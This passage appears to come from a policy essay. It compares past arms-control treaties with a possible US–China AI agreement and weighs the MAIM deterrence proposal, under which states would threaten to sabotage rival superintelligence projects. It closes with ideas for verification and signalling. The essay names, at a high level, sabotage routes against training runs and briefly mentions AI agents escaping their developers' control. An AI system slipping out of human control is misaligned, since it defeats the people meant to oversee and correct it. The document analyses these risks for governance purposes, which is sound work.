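In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of the bombs first. Neither trusted the other enough to accept its order of events, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if one side had to open its data centres before the other accepted any limits. But only the United States had the bomb in 1946, whereas the United States and China both have frontier AI developers now, so they could take matching steps on the same day.

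The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how far international inspection can go. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finke thinks governments tolerated inspections because they strongly believed the risk of nuclear war was unacceptable. Most members kept their promises, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. Iraq hid a weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War from inspectors who mostly checked declared material. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. An AI treaty couldn't copy the unequal terms, because it would have to restrain the strongest powers most. Nuclear inspectors can also look for traces of enriched uranium, which has few uses, whereas the chips that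 train a forbidden model have many ordinary uses, such as running a shopping website.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin later admitted the violation as Russia's president. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Violations of an AI agreement may be easier to detect, since a small laboratory can grow germs but today's largest training runs need sites that satellites can see. But states would probably be less willing to give up superhuman AI. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 partly because it doubted their military value, and few generals would doubt the military value of superhuman AI.

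Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit commercial factories as well as military sites. Chemical companies helped work out the rules, and a factory may cover sensitive equipment if it shows in another way that it is complying. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. A power to inspect is less useful if governments are reluctant to use it. AI companies might accept similar protection for their secrets, but inspectors could not prove a model harmless by testing it, as a chemist can check a sample for a banned substance.

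The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, and companies could profit by selling substitutes. Almost every country eventually joined. Restrictions on chips could put similar pressure on smaller states, but there is no harmless substitute for the military power that governments might want from superhuman AI. Finke adds that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, so governments had time to leave the limits for a later protocol. Delaying limits on AI in the same way would be much riskier.

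The United States and the Soviet Union each gave up a possible advantage when they agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty lasted 30 years, until George W. Bush decided that it hindered protection from terrorists and rogue states and the United States withdrew after six months' notice. A treaty can therefore last for decades and still end when one government changes its view of the danger. Russia had time to respond because radars and interceptors take years to build, but a country that left an AI treaty with its chips and model weights intact could resume training the same day.

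### Years of talks

The start dates in this table are partly a matter of judgement, because governments often discuss a subject for years before they negotiate seriously.

| Agreement | Proposal or talks | Agreed text | In force | Total, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1953 | 1956 | 1957 | 4 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | 6 |
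| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 | 3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | 1997 | 17 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1982 | 1987 | 1989 | 7 |

Talks as quick as those on missile defence would take three years. If the compute behind frontier models kept doubling every six months, it would grow 64-fold in that time, and negotiators would have to revise any compute threshold several times before they signed.

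Talks don't always take this long. In the winter of 1921–22, five naval powers meeting in Washington agreed to limit their battleships in about 12 weeks. The American delegation opened by offering to scrap many of its own ships, the governments were eager to save money, and battleships are easy to count. The limits held for over a decade before Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Sufficiently alarmed leaders could reach an AI agreement quickly too, but only if engineers had already built and tested ways to check compliance.

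### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They expect governments to restrain one another with threats instead.

Suppose China learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the United States kept control of the system, it could dominate China, and if it lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else. China therefore has a reason to disable the project either way, and the United States has the same reason to disable a Chinese one. If both governments understand this, neither should expect to finish such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, though a country in MAIM threatens to act before its rival finishes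 rather than to retaliate after an attack.

A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training, launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power, or bomb the site. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary. They also think developers couldn't easily protect themselves by moving underground, because construction would take three to five times as long.

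"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments make clear which actions would provoke which response, keep data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept each side vulnerable. It also recommends inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots. These additions make MAIM begin to resemble a treaty. The draft halt treaty by Scher and colleagues also permits sabotage as a last resort, but only after governments have agreed on limits.

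Critics have asked how a state would know when to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor information makes any race dangerous, and that inspections would improve the information. This reply is only partly convincing, because a mistaken report will do more harm if a government plans to attack before it is too late than if it plans to wait.

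Peter Wildeford makes a related objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear attack is a clear event to respond to, whereas AI improves in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at AI systems that design their successors with full autonomy. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line, since the United States hasn't said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. But a cyberattack that cuts off power is easy to notice. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic under human direction, and an outsider could easily miss the point at which humans were only nominally in charge.

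Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that defied it would at worst lose the project it would have given up by obeying. If, for example, success is worth 100 and a failed attempt wastes 20, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than five times in six. Hendrycks and Khoja answer with the more modest claim that, even if a rival did try, the threat would make it spend money on protection and might push it towards less dangerous methods.

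Escalation is probably the most serious problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the real aggression and that a gradual series of responses gives both sides time to stop. But each government would probably call its own sabotage self-defence and its rival's an act of war. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, which helps a saboteur hide but could also lead a government to mistake a software fault for an attack.

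Oscar Delaney reviewed this debate in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* and broke the prediction behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) into three steps. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are his own judgement, and he notes that the steps affect one another. Even so, the estimate suggests that governments shouldn't rely on MAIM alone.

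Mueller and Mazarr, who wrote their critique with Rehman, have also looked for ways to maintain stability without threats of attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand hostile uses of advanced AI, whoever develops it first. Better defences would reduce the winner's advantage, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues a smaller advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. These defences would help much less against a system that had escaped everyone's control.

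### Signs that rivals are willing

A government's promise to cooperate is weak evidence that it will, because a government that intended to cheat would make the same promise. Governments could give stronger evidence by doing things that are inconvenient or embarrassing for them.

The easiest step would be for American and Chinese institutes to test separately whether the same open-weight model helps with cyberattacks, then compare their results. If the results matched, each institute could test one of its own country's closed models, with the other side choosing some of the questions. A government would be making a real concession if it let its institute report a bad result about a leading national company.

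The incident channel offers another test. Each side could call the other at random hours and publish how often someone with the authority to act answered within an hour. These drills would show only that the line worked. It would mean more if one government used the line to admit, before the other side found out, that a company on its territory had lost control of an agent.

Rival states would also need to agree on what counts as a breach. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines would work. One thought that the more concrete a red line became, the less it had to do with the danger behind it. Negotiators would face the same problem when choosing between limits on compute and limits on abilities.

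An agreement could attach penalties to some rules and require only talks under others. An undeclared computing cluster above an agreed size, or a refusal to admit inspectors, would count as a breach and bring penalties. Signs that AI was doing most of a company's research would oblige the two governments to meet within days, without either having to accuse the other. To check that both sides understood the rules the same way, officials could write 20 imaginary cases and have each side classify them separately. If the two sides disagreed about half the cases, they would need to settle those before signing.
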